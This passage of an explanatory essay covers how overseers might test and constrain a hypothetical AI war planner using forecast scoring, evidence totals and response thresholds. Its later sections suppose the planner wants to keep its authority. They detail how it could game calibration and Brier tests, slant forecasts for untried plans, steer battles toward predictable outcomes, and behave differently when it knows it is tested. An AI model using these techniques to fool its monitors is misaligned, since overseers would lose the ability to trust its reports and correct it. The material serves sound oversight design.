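They also need the odds they put on the rival's picture before phase one. If these were 1 to 9, multiplying by 21.6 gives 2.4 to 1, or a 71% chance that the rival's picture is right. If they were 1 to 99, the chance is only 18%.

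Next, they ask for the chance of taking the pass under each picture, given the brigade's present position and strength. Say it is 80% if the planner's picture is right and 30% if the rival's is. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the overall chance of success is

0.29 × 80% + 0.71 × 30% = 45%.

Before phase one, the same weights would have given 75%. The table also shows the result using the joint forecasts' total of 9.0. The joint forecasts allow for setbacks with a common cause.

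| Prior odds against the rival | Evidence total | Chance that the rival's picture is right | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 21.6 | 71% | 45% |
| 1 to 9 | 9.0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 to 99 | 21.6 | 18% | 71% |
| 1 to 99 | 9.0 | 8% | 76% |

The 3.8 from averaging the ratios does not belong in this table because it is a cautious test of the planner, not a measure of how well the rival's picture fits.

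The prior matters more here than the correction for common causes, and it is easy to abuse. A commander who dislikes the result can always claim to have trusted the planner at 99 to 1 from the start, though those odds are hard to defend for a system that has never planned a real war. The overseers should write down the prior odds before phase one and base them on evidence, such as how often the planner beat comparable rivals in exercises.

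The calculation assumes that one of the two pictures is exactly right, which is unlikely. The overseers can add a third, in which each setback had a 30% chance and the sixth phase has a 60% chance of success. Suppose they initially gave the planner's picture a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each. The record fits the third picture 8.8 times as well as it fits the planner's, and the overall chance of success is 47%, close to the earlier 45%.

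The 80% and the 30% are the weakest numbers in the calculation, because nobody can score them until the attack is over, and a planner with accurate phase forecasts could still be wrong about the pass. But including them separates good surprises from bad ones. In 1991 a rival like Mearsheimer, who expected an easier war, would have given the campaign at least as good a chance as the pessimists did, so evidence in the rival's favour would not have lowered the estimated chance of success.

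### Continuing or stopping

Whether a 45% chance of success justifies the attack depends on what happens if the brigade stops. The overseers can compare the options by scoring the capture of the pass as 100 and a failed attack as 0. If the brigade can stay in the mill town and defend it, stopping might score 50, so the attack would need a chance of success above 50%. The uncorrected total of 45% falls short, but allowing for common causes raises it to 55%, which would make the attack worth trying.

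The casualties of the first thirty days should not affect this comparison, because they are the same whether the brigade attacks or stops. Subtracting the same amount from all three outcomes leaves the required 50% unchanged. Their consequences do count, because a tired brigade with fewer guns has a lower chance of taking the pass. A failed attack would add to the casualties, however natural it is to feel that stopping would waste the soldiers already lost.

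Abandoning a plan midway can be more dangerous than finishing it or never starting. A brigade on the near bank can stay there, but one that has just crossed the river would have to withdraw under fire over a single floating bridge. The next table gives invented values for stopping at three points. For simplicity, it keeps the success rates at 80% and 30% throughout and uses prior odds of 1 to 9 against the rival.

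| Where the brigade is | Value of stopping | Evidence total that justifies stopping | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near bank, after phase two | 60 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Just across the river, after phase three | 35 | 81 | 4.3 |
| Mill town, after phase five | 50 | 13.5 | 21.6 |

The thresholds come from a short formula. If *O* is the prior odds in the planner's favour, *C* the cost of responding when the planner is right, and *L* the loss avoided when the rival is right, the overseers should respond once the evidence total exceeds

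*O* × *C* / *L*.

In the mill town, stopping loses 80 − 50 = 30 if the planner is right and gains 50 − 30 = 20 if the rival is. The threshold is therefore 9 × 30/20 = 13.5. With prior odds of 1 to 99, it would be 148.5, and the brigade would attack again. If stopping were worth less than 30, no amount of evidence for the rival would justify it, because the attack is worth 30 even if the rival is right.

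The river crossing is the important point in this campaign because the total needed to stop rises from 6 just before it to 81 just after. The overseers should put as many good questions as they can into the first two phases, and perhaps delay the crossing until the late answers from phase two have arrived.

This comparison assumes that continuing means carrying out the whole plan. In practice, the overseers can approve one phase and then reassess, which makes continuing somewhat more attractive than it appears in the table, unless that phase makes it impossible to turn back.

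### Responses fixed in advance

Stopping is also not the only possible response. Cheaper ones have a lower *C*, so they should begin at lower totals. The overseers might agree on this list before phase one, again with prior odds of 9 to 1 in the planner's favour:

| Response | Cost if the planner is right, against loss avoided if the rival is right | Adverse total needed | When the campaign reached it |
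|---|---|---|---|
| Ask twice as many questions in the next phase | 1 to 5 | 1.8 | After phase two |
| Have the staff write a second plan | 1 to 3 | 3 | After phase three |
| Pause at the next defensible position | 2 to 3 | 6 | After phase four |
| Let the planner advise only on supply and transport | 1 to 1 | 9 | After phase four |
| End the attack and withdraw to a position the brigade can hold | 3 to 2 | 13.5 | After phase five |

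With the joint forecasts, the total would have risen more slowly. The extra questions would have started after phase three, and work on the second plan would have started after phase four. The final total of about 9 would have been high enough to justify a pause and cast doubt on the planner's authority, but not high enough to justify ending the attack.

False alarms will be common at the top of the list. By Ville's inequality, a planner with the right probabilities has at most a 56% chance of ever reaching 1.8 and at most a 7% chance of ever reaching 13.5. Frequent false alarms are tolerable if each takes only a few hours of staff work. Overseers who want at most a 5% chance of withdrawing by mistake should raise the last threshold to 20, if they accept reacting later to a bad planner. They should also keep the list secret, since an enemy who knew the thresholds could try to trigger them.

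Work on the second plan should start early because it gives the overseers another option to compare with the first. If both forecasters give a different route to the pass a 60% chance of success, the overseers can weigh the first plan, which the planner puts at 45%, against that route as well as against staying in the mill town. Both forecasters need to submit sealed forecasts for the new plan, and the staff who wrote it should not supply the rival forecaster's. A pause gives time for this, though the enemy can use the same days to dig in.

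The staff can reduce the planner's authority without abandoning its plan. For example, they can go on with the attack but use the rival's casualty estimates to decide how many hospital beds and reserves it needs. They can also restore some of the planner's authority later if new forecasts over several phases show that it has improved.

The evidence total measures only surprise, so the overseers need a separate limit on losses. If a planner gives a 90% chance of more than 150 casualties and is right, the total does not rise, but the commander may still find the losses too high. Washington set such a limit in 1991. Mueller cites a Pentagon report that the Coalition was to lose no more than the equivalent of three companies per brigade, which he puts at about 9,000 American casualties.

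The commander must be able to override the list, because no table can cover everything that might happen in a valley in thirty days. But an override should require something of the commander, such as recording a reason, a probability that the next phase will succeed, and the result that would show the override was a mistake. The clerk would seal these with the other forecasts, and the division would settle them in the same way.

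## Forecasts written to pass the test

So far we have assumed that the planner's mistakes are honest. Suppose instead that training has left it with the aim of staying in charge, and that it chooses the probabilities it reports to serve that aim, without trying to change the battle itself.

Suppose the planner correctly estimates a 10% chance for ten of the campaign's twenty possible setbacks and a 50% chance for the other ten. If it reports these estimates, its expected Brier score is 0.17, the average of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it hedges by reporting 30% for all twenty, it stays calibrated, because about six should happen, but its expected score worsens to 0.21. Correct forecasts of 30% would have the same expected score (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), so nothing in the record looks wrong.

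As with the questions that depend on the river, the overseers will notice only if a rival forecaster has more information. If one of the safer events and five of the riskier ones happen, a rival that gave the true probabilities ends with an evidence total of about 7.7 against the planner, which is a warning but well short of 20.

Hedging worsens the planner's score, so the planner gains from it only if the forecasts also affect what the commander does. Suppose the planner forecasts twenty separate raids, and the commander refuses any raid with a forecast chance of a setback above 30%. The commander would approve ten raids if the forecasts were truthful and all twenty if they were hedged. If the limit were 20%, the planner could still get thirteen approved by reporting a 19% chance for each, which is the average for the ten safer raids and three of the dangerous ones.

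### What a calibration test lets through

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026; first presented in 2024) shows exactly how far a forecaster can slant its reports in the long run without failing a calibration test. In the paper's model, an expert who knows the true probabilities sends a forecast every period. The decision-maker believes the forecasts as long as past ones match how often the events occurred, and failing the test leaves the expert worse off. The expert can pass with any forecasts made by merging truthful ones and reporting their average, which is called a "mean-preserving contraction". It can't make its forecasts more extreme than the truth and still pass.

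In one of their examples, each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the day before. Truthful forecasts of rain are therefore 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, a forecaster who instead gives 60% and 40% also passes, while one who gives 100% and 0% fails.

Merging can hide a great deal. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, but precise ones help its reputation. With suitable weights on the two aims, its best calibrated strategy is to announce only 15% or 85%. When the truth is 5%, it says 15% eight times out of nine and 85% the ninth time. When the truth is 95%, it does the reverse. Among the days on which it says 15%, the market is good on

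8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 95% = 15%,

so it passes. A planner that treated setbacks this way would tell the commander 15% on one in nine of the occasions when a setback was almost certain.

The result assumes an endless series of forecasts and a process whose statistics don't change. A campaign leaves more room for slanted forecasts. If a planner makes 20 forecasts that each put the chance of a setback at 20% when the true chance is 30%, there will be six setbacks on average instead of four. But even if the 20% forecasts were correct, there would be six or more setbacks in about one campaign out of five.

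The Brier score is harder to game because it measures more than calibration. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) splits it into a calibration score and a "refinement" score. The refinement score is the best Brier score achievable by replacing each of the forecaster's stated values with a better number. If a planner forecasts 20% for events that happen 45% of the time, the overseers can learn to read its 20% as 45%. But if it forecasts 30% for both the 10% events and the 50% events, relabelling cannot separate them, and the refinement score stays at about 0.21.

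### Passing without knowing anything

A planner can pass some tests without any knowledge of the true probabilities, which merging requires. Suppose questions settle one at a time and the overseers require only that the planner's average forecast match the overall frequency of setbacks. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a forecaster that can pass this test by starting at 50%, then forecasting 100% whenever its average forecast has been too low and 0% whenever it has been too high.

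This means predicting that each event will go the same way as the last one. After twenty questions, the average forecast differs from the actual frequency by exactly 2.5 percentage points, whatever the outcomes. If setbacks and quiet results alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong, but the planner still passes.

A calibration test is stricter, because the frequencies must match at each stated value. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that an ignorant forecaster can pass this too. It treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so the forecasts are always far off. But a forecaster that may randomise can bring its probabilities as close to the frequencies as it likes.

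In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses whole percentages and, for each one, keeps count of how many more or fewer events happened than its forecasts implied. Suppose the count is three more at 40% and one fewer at 41%. The forecaster now chooses between the two at random, with a one-in-four chance of saying 40% and a three-in-four chance of saying 41%. If the event happens, it either adds to the surplus at 40% or reduces the shortfall at 41%. If it doesn't happen, either the surplus shrinks or the shortfall grows. Weighted by the size of the existing errors, the good and bad effects almost cancel on average, so neither outcome can make the errors pile up.

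The forecaster can always find two such neighbours, or a value with no error, because events must happen between 0% and 100% of the time. The method uses only past tallies and no information about the next event. According to *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, such methods work even for forecasting an opponent's behaviour, provided the opponent doesn't see the random draw before acting.

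### Why better tests have the same flaw

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond calibration. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) restates his theorem, which covers every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts an expert makes along the way. If an expert who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass such a test, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant expert can be almost as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes are.

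The proof uses another game, in which Nature picks the true probabilities and the forecaster picks a theory, meaning a rule that gives a probability for the next event after any possible history. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could report them and pass, say, 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who doesn't know them can draw a theory at random, with the right odds, and still pass about 95% of the time whatever Nature picked.

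A planner could in principle game the campaign's evidence total, because choosing its forecasts by a lottery with the right probabilities would give it at least a 95% chance of staying below 20. If it could predict the rival's numbers, it could copy them instead of using a lottery, and every likelihood ratio would be 1.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The forecaster knows the test, may randomise and may offer any theory, while the tester knows nothing about how the events arise. Shmaya extended the result to endless series of forecasts in 2008, so more time alone does not help the tester. But Sandroni and Shmaya point out that these proofs show only that a winning lottery over theories exists, not how to construct it, so a planner may be unable to find one for a complicated test. Unfortunately, the procedure for passing a calibration test is short.

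Keeping the test secret helps a little. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show that choosing a test at random does not protect the tester if the expert knows the probability of each choice. They also consider a tester and an expert who choose simultaneously. In one example with very harsh tests, which may fail even a truthful expert with probability 5/8, an ignorant expert who foresees the tester's choice can pass with probability close to 3/8, while a tester who foresees the expert's method can hold that probability to 2/8. The overseers should therefore fix their checks in advance but keep them secret from the planner.

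### Demanding the whole theory

The forecasts a planner makes as events unfold reveal little about what it would have forecast if events had gone differently. A tester who has the planner's complete theory from the start can use those other forecasts too. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proved in 2006 that this allows a test that an ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, constructed such a test without that assumption.

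Their tester lists possible histories and marks off a group of similar histories around each one. Each group is so narrow that the expert's own theory gives it hardly any probability. The theory fails if the real history lands in one of these groups no matter how narrow the tester makes them. A true theory is practically certain to pass. But whatever lottery an expert uses to pick a theory, the expert is certain to fail on a very large set of histories.

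"Very large" is a technical term here and does not mean probable, so Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail. They also do not recommend the test. In their other paper, on strategic manipulation, they show that if the number of forecasts is fixed beforehand, an ignorant expert can again be almost as likely to pass as a truthful one, even if it must hand over its whole theory. The test therefore offers no guarantee for a thirty-day campaign.

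Asking for the other branches may still be worthwhile. If the planner gave four probabilities before each phase for every possible combination of earlier results, it would have to supply

4 × (1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 + 65,536) = 279,620

numbers. No staff could write that many, but an AI planner could. A cheaper method would be to store a frozen copy of the planner before phase one. The overseers could then ask the copy what it would have forecast if the bridge had held. They could also check whether the planner's later explanations match what the copy says when it receives the same reports. Such a copy is only roughly a complete theory, because real reports contain far more than yes-or-no results.

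### Permitting only some theories

Sandroni's proof assumes that the average of any two permitted theories is also permitted. Suppose one theory gives every setback a 10% chance and another gives every setback a 90% chance. If a coin toss decides which theory is true, the first setback has a 50% chance. An expert could report this mixture as a single theory. The overseers can make the proof's assumption fail by ruling out theories that stay too close to 50%.

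*Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* contains a test built on this idea. The average squared distance of the expert's forecasts from 50% must be large enough. The expert must also give the actual outcomes at least *K* times the probability they would have if every forecast were 50%. With enough forecasts, a truthful expert whose theory is permitted will almost certainly pass. But for any lottery an ignorant expert uses, there is some permitted truth under which it will probably fail.

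A campaign can use a weak version of this. Suppose the planner gives each of the twenty events a 20% chance of being a setback, and *K* is 1, so it only has to do at least as well as the coin-flip forecaster. It passes if there are six setbacks or fewer. It would pass in 91% of campaigns if 20% is right, but in only 6% if it is bluffing and every event is a toss-up. If *K* were 20, a bluffing planner would almost never pass, but a truthful one would pass only 63% of the time. In the invented campaign, with nine setbacks, the coin-flip forecaster beats the planner by about 22 to 1.

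Other restrictions need more data. One might allow only exchangeable theories, in which the order of events doesn't matter. Sandroni and Shmaya found a test for these that an ignorant expert cannot manipulate, but it needs an infinite series of forecasts, and the impossibility result still holds for finite data. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues require the expert to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. If the planner named day twelve, only twelve questions would remain. Even if it correctly forecast a 20% chance of setbacks, the observed share would typically differ from that by about 12 percentage points.

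Testers can also relax the requirement that a truthful expert pass whatever the truth is. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart shows that testing generally becomes possible if the tester has prior beliefs about how events arise and accepts a small risk, judged by those beliefs, of failing a truthful expert. The overseers have such beliefs, but Stewart's test also needs a long series of forecasts to compare with what happened.

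### Setting experts against each other

Rejecting a planner helps little unless the overseers have something better to rely on. *On comparison of expert* (2017) makes this point about expert testing in general. A tester who dismisses an expert will probably turn to another source, possibly an untested one, so it makes sense to test the sources against each other.

Comparing experts also avoids the impossibility theorem in some cases. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a simple test that identifies which of two experts knows the true probabilities. It needs only a fixed, finite number of forecasts and no predictions about branches that didn't happen. With one expert, a coin toss between two theories is indistinguishable from a third theory, as in the example above, but a second expert who knows how the coin landed makes it possible to tell them apart.

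*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a related check called cross-calibration. The tester checks each expert's calibration separately for each forecast the other expert gave. In the hedging example, the planner says 30% for all twenty events, while an informed rival says 10% for half of them and 50% for the rest. Setbacks happened in about half of the events the rival put at 50%, so the planner's forecasts no longer look calibrated, but the rival's still do. A true expert always passes this test in the long run, and a false one fails under all but a technically small set of true distributions.

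Sandroni and Olszewski replied in 2009 with *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*. According to the summary in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016), two experts who both know nothing can each pass a comparative test without coordinating, even if the tester has infinite data. The test can therefore reveal an informed expert only if at least one of the two is informed. In the valley, this is another reason to choose a well-informed rival.

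Comparing the planner's and the rival's recommendations instead of their forecasts would probably make things worse, even though decisions matter more than forecasts. Tests of forecasts typically reward experts for reporting their most accurate probabilities, but *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that tests of decisions lack this advantage when nobody can observe what the rejected decision would have led to.

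### Contracts that an ignorant expert would refuse

A tester can also let experts sort themselves. Barreras and Riascos pay each expert according to how far its Brier score beats the other's, plus a small bonus. For a single yes-or-no event, the payment to the planner could be

rival's Brier score − planner's Brier score + 0.01.

If the planner knows the true probability *q* and the rival says *r*, the planner's expected payment is (*r* − *q*)² + 0.01, which is always positive. Now suppose the planner knows only that *q* is either 10% or 50%, and fears that the rival knows which. Its safest forecast is 30%, which gives an expected payment of 0.01 − 0.2² = −0.03 if the rival does know. A sufficiently cautious planner would refuse the contract. The contract needs only one event to work, but two ignorant experts who give identical forecasts each collect the 0.01 bonus.

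*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) studies a single expert whose skill is finding things out. The expert receives a payment, names the outcome it thinks least likely and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. In the paper's example, one of two outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. A pilot study points to the more likely one 75% of the time. Without the study, an expert who thinks both possibilities equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. The study reduces this to 37.5%. With a payment of 45 and a penalty of 100, an expert without the study expects to lose 5, while one who can run it expects to gain 7.5 before the study's cost.

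Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that charlatans with certain beliefs will accept any contract that is acceptable to every real expert. An ignorant planner will accept such a contract if it is highly confident in its forecasts.

A campaign is long enough for such contracts, but they are poorly suited to an AI planner. In the models, an expert who refuses the contract loses nothing. A planner that refused to have its authority depend on its forecasts would presumably lose that authority at once, so it would do better to accept and hope its forecasts score well. Paying the planner would not help either, unless training had made it value money. Rewarding it for beating its rival would be safer than rewarding it for calibration, but its willingness to accept would reveal little about what it knows.

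### A minimum sharpness

For the valley, the overseers could agree on a minimum average squared distance from 50%. If *p* is the planner's probability, this distance is (*p* − 0.5)² = 0.25 − *p*(1 − *p*), where *p*(1 − *p*) is the expected Brier score if *p* is correct. A minimum of 0.06 therefore requires that expected score to average 0.19 or lower.

The next table again uses the ten events with a 10% chance and the ten with a 50% chance. It covers the case where one of the 10% events and five of the 50% events happen.

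| Planner's report | Sharpness | Likelihood ratio in its favour against a coin-flip forecaster | Evidence total against it from a fully informed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (10% and 50%) | 0.08 | 39.7 | 1 |
| 30% for everything | 0.04 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 20% for everything | 0.09 | 3.0 | 13.4 |

The minimum rules out the hedge in the second row. The planner can get around the minimum by forecasting 20% for every outcome, but then it does worse against both comparison forecasters.

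The right minimum depends on how predictable the questions are, which the overseers may misjudge. If every event is a toss-up, an honest planner will fall below the minimum. Its forecasts then give the overseers little reason to trust it with the campaign, but they shouldn't treat the shortfall as dishonesty. They should either find more predictable questions or judge the plan on other grounds.

### Asking the same thing in different ways

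A planner that gives every outcome a 30% chance will give inconsistent forecasts if the overseers also ask about the opposite outcome. The chances of the bridge falling and of it holding must add up to 100%, so they can't both be 30%. If the planner gives a 30% chance to heavy casualties, to losing the bridge, and to both together, it must also give a 30% chance that at least one happens. These forecasts imply that neither happens without the other, which events may soon refute.

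Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind. As in the earlier study of stock market forecasts, the measure of inconsistency is a gambler's guaranteed profit. If the planner gives an event the probability *a* and its opposite the probability *b*, the profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

For 50% and 60%, this is about 0.01, the limit the researchers chose for passing. It is 0.02 for 10% and 80%, and 0.06 for 89% and 1%. Each pair misses a total of 100% by ten points, but the same gap matters more near certainty.

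The researchers ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of related questions. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the correlation may be different for newer models.

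A developer can also train a planner to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks they had targeted but not on the others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. The overseers should therefore withhold some checks from the developer and put related questions to separate copies of the planner that can't see each other's answers. A capable planner could still hedge consistently, so the checks catch only careless slanting.

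### When the planner knows that someone is checking

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 language models played the leader of a country and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 scenarios, which combined high or low values for the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. It judged each scenario ten times with an ordinary prompt and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

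The added sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The smallest drop was 5.4 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The models' apparent priorities also changed. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models under the ordinary prompt. With the added sentence, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12, mostly because success and domestic support lost influence. There was only weak evidence that the models gave civilian deaths more relative weight.

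Chupilkin does not take this as proof of deception. The scenarios were very simple, the added sentence was unusually blunt, and the study measured willingness to fight, not probabilities. A planner might well give the same forecasts with or without an audience, but the result is a good reason not to assume so, especially if overseers want to rely on its record from peacetime tests.

The staff can check whether the planner forecasts differently when it is scored by asking for some probabilities in routine staff work, with no mention of scoring, and comparing them with the sealed forecasts for the same events. A gap that persists after allowing for random variation in the planner's answers would need an explanation. The staff could also have the planner answer twelve questions before each phase, seal the file, and then have a clerk draw the four that count. They would have to write settlement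 rules for all twelve, but the planner couldn't give careful answers only to the questions that count. Any of the twelve might still count, so the draw can't show how the planner would answer if it weren't being scored.

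## When the planner or the enemy can change the outcome

The planner's orders help decide whether the bridge falls, whereas a weather forecaster can't affect whether it rains. The planner can therefore get a good score either by forecasting the battle well or by steering it towards outcomes that are easy to forecast.

Suppose the planner can recommend one of two plans for closing the pass. One has a 60% chance of success, and the other is certain to fail. If the planner forecasts honestly, its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first plan and 0 for the second. Lower scores are better, so a planner that optimises only its score would recommend the second plan and honestly forecast its failure. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts once someone has chosen the plan, but it also favours plans with predictable results.

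No commander would approve a plan with a forecast of 0%, so the steering would be subtler. Suppose the planner gave the enemy a 5% chance of holding the ridge's northern hill on day twelve. By day ten the guns have moved and the brigade no longer needs the hill. Losing it would still give the planner a worse logarithmic score (3.0) than keeping it (0.05), so the score rewards the planner for leaving a company there under shellfire for two more days.

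CRPS can also penalise an advance that goes better than forecast. Suppose the planner was certain that the brigade would hold eight kilometres of the valley road at the end of a phase, and then the enemy collapses. Advancing to twelve kilometres would worsen the planner's CRPS from 0 to 4, while halting at the predicted line, perhaps to let supplies catch up, would keep it at 0. The adverse total removes this incentive to halt because it penalises only excessive optimism, but it does not help in the case of the company on the hill.

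Deadlines create a similar problem. The bridge question is about who holds the bridge at noon on day six, so a counterattack with heavy losses at eleven could save the planner's score even if the enemy retook the bridge at one. After the phase, the clerk could pick the hour that counts at random from the last twelve. Holding the bridge for just one of those hours would then help the planner only one time in twelve. The division would need drone images for all twelve hours.

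### Forecasts for plans that nobody tries

The commander could ask for forecasts for both plans and pick the plan with the better forecast. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 why this can fail, using an example that *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) restates. One option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the 50% option, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is 0.69, where lower is better. If the forecaster claims that the 50% option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the other one, and the expected score improves to 0.56. The false forecast is not penalized, because nobody finds out what the rejected option would have led to. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all options and outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best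 forecast.

A planner could protect its own plan in the same way. Suppose its plan has a 45% chance of closing the pass, and the staff have drafted a route with a 60% chance. If the planner gives the staff's route 20%, the commander keeps the planner's plan, and no later event can contradict the 20% because the staff's route is never tried. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls forecasts "observationally correct" if they are right about every option the decision-maker might choose, and "counterfactually correct" if they are right about the options that have no chance of being chosen. The campaign's scores can test only for observational correctness.

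Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, found that to get honest forecasts for every option, the decision-maker must give each option some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant never marks, but they will prepare equally for all of them if the assistant picks the question at random and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked.

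Suppose the commander takes the plan with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. An honest planner's expected score is then

0.95 × (0.24 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0 / 0.05) = 0.24.

If the planner falsely gives the 60% plan no chance, its expected score rises to 0.60, whichever plan the commander favours as a result. Lying therefore no longer helps the planner, but one time in twenty the commander would have to send the brigade to certain defeat. With one such choice in each of five phases, the commander would have a 23% chance of deliberately choosing the losing plan at least once.

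The 5% could be much smaller, since Chen and colleagues show that any chance above zero is enough in theory. But at one in a thousand, the commander would have to multiply the score by a thousand whenever the bad plan was drawn. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to following a random draw that picks a terrible option, and that very small chances require enormous amounts of training data. Randomising makes more sense when the commander would accept either option, such as two roads for a supply convoy. In wargames, the overseers can randomise freely.

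### Rewarding the result

Another approach is to reward the planner for what the brigade achieves. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its results, and a decision-maker who follows the recommendation. They prove that a reward can give the expert a strict incentive to recommend the best action and to state its expected value honestly. But the reward can't also give a strict incentive to report other details honestly, such as the probability of a particular outcome, without distorting the recommendation.

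Every reward that works in their setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. In a simple version, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the planner states a chance of success *m*. It receives *m* shares, each worth 1 if the plan succeeds, and pays *m*²/2 for them. If the true chance is *q*, its expected reward is

*mq* − *m*²/2,

which is largest when *m* equals *q*. An honest planner therefore expects *q*²/2, or 0.18 for the 60% plan and nothing for the doomed one. Higher is better here, so the planner now prefers the better plan.

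In the campaign, the planner's reward should therefore depend on whether it closes the pass, and not on its twenty intermediate forecasts. Even a small weight on the forecasts can distort its choice of plan. Suppose one plan has a 60% chance of success and four possible setbacks at 50% each, so its expected Brier scores add up to 1. Another has a 50% chance of success, but its setbacks are perfectly predictable, so its scores add up to 0. If the reward is 1 for success minus *w* times the total Brier score, the expected reward is 0.6 − *w* for the better plan and 0.5 for the worse one. The planner will recommend the worse plan whenever *w* is above 0.1.

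Scoring only the forecast of final success is safer. The expected reward is then *q* − *wq*(1 − *q*), which still rises with *q* if *w* is at most 1. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* reaches a similar but more general conclusion, that a suitably scaled proper score can accompany a reward for results.

Results are a slow and noisy basis for a reward, however, since a good plan with a 60% chance of success fails four times in ten. The overseers must also decide in advance how to weigh casualties and damage to the town against closing the pass, because a planner rewarded only for closing the pass might sacrifice most of the brigade to do it. Hudson considers this kind of specification a serious difficulty.

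The problem gets harder when a forecaster can also act, such as by sending the trucks or assigning the drones. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a betting market on a terrorist attack may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. They describe all the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for harming the organisation that pays for the forecasts. With *n* forecasters, the organisation may have to pay roughly *n* times as much in the worst case as it would under rules without this protection. This is probably because each forecaster who could do serious damage needs a stake large enough to outweigh the gain from doing it. If dozens of AI agents run the brigade's trucks, guns and drones, it would be simpler not to reward any of them for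 forecasting.

### When the forecast itself changes the battle

A forecaster who gives no orders can still affect events, because people react to forecasts. Suppose the commander reinforces a bridge whenever the planner puts the chance of losing it above 50%. Suppose also that the bridge always holds with reinforcements and always falls without them. Then no single forecast can be correct. The planner can still give correct conditional forecasts, a 0% chance of loss with reinforcements and 100% without, but only if the forecast affects the bridge solely through the commander's decision. If the garrison hears the forecast and becomes demoralized, the conditional forecasts may be wrong too.

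Sometimes several forecasts would be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers act on the prediction, so a higher forecast makes a run on the bank more likely. If the AI says *p*, the true chance becomes

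*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true in the sense that each produces exactly the chance it states. But none of them gives the best Brier score:

| Forecast of a run | True chance after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

An AI optimizing only for its score would announce that a bank run was certain, and it would nearly always be right because the announcement would lead depositors to withdraw their money. Similarly, a garrison could give up because everyone expects its position to fall.

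Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best forecast *p* differs from the true chance by (*p* − 0.5) × *s*, where *s* measures how strongly the forecast affects the event. Suppose the commander gives a position less artillery support when the planner forecasts a higher chance of losing it, so that every 10 points added to the forecast raise the true chance of loss by 2 points (*s* = 0.2). If an honest forecast for one hill would be 20%, the planner gets a better expected score by forecasting 10%, which makes the true chance 18%. The score improves only from 0.160 to 0.154 (lower is better), but the commander gets a forecast that is too low by almost half.

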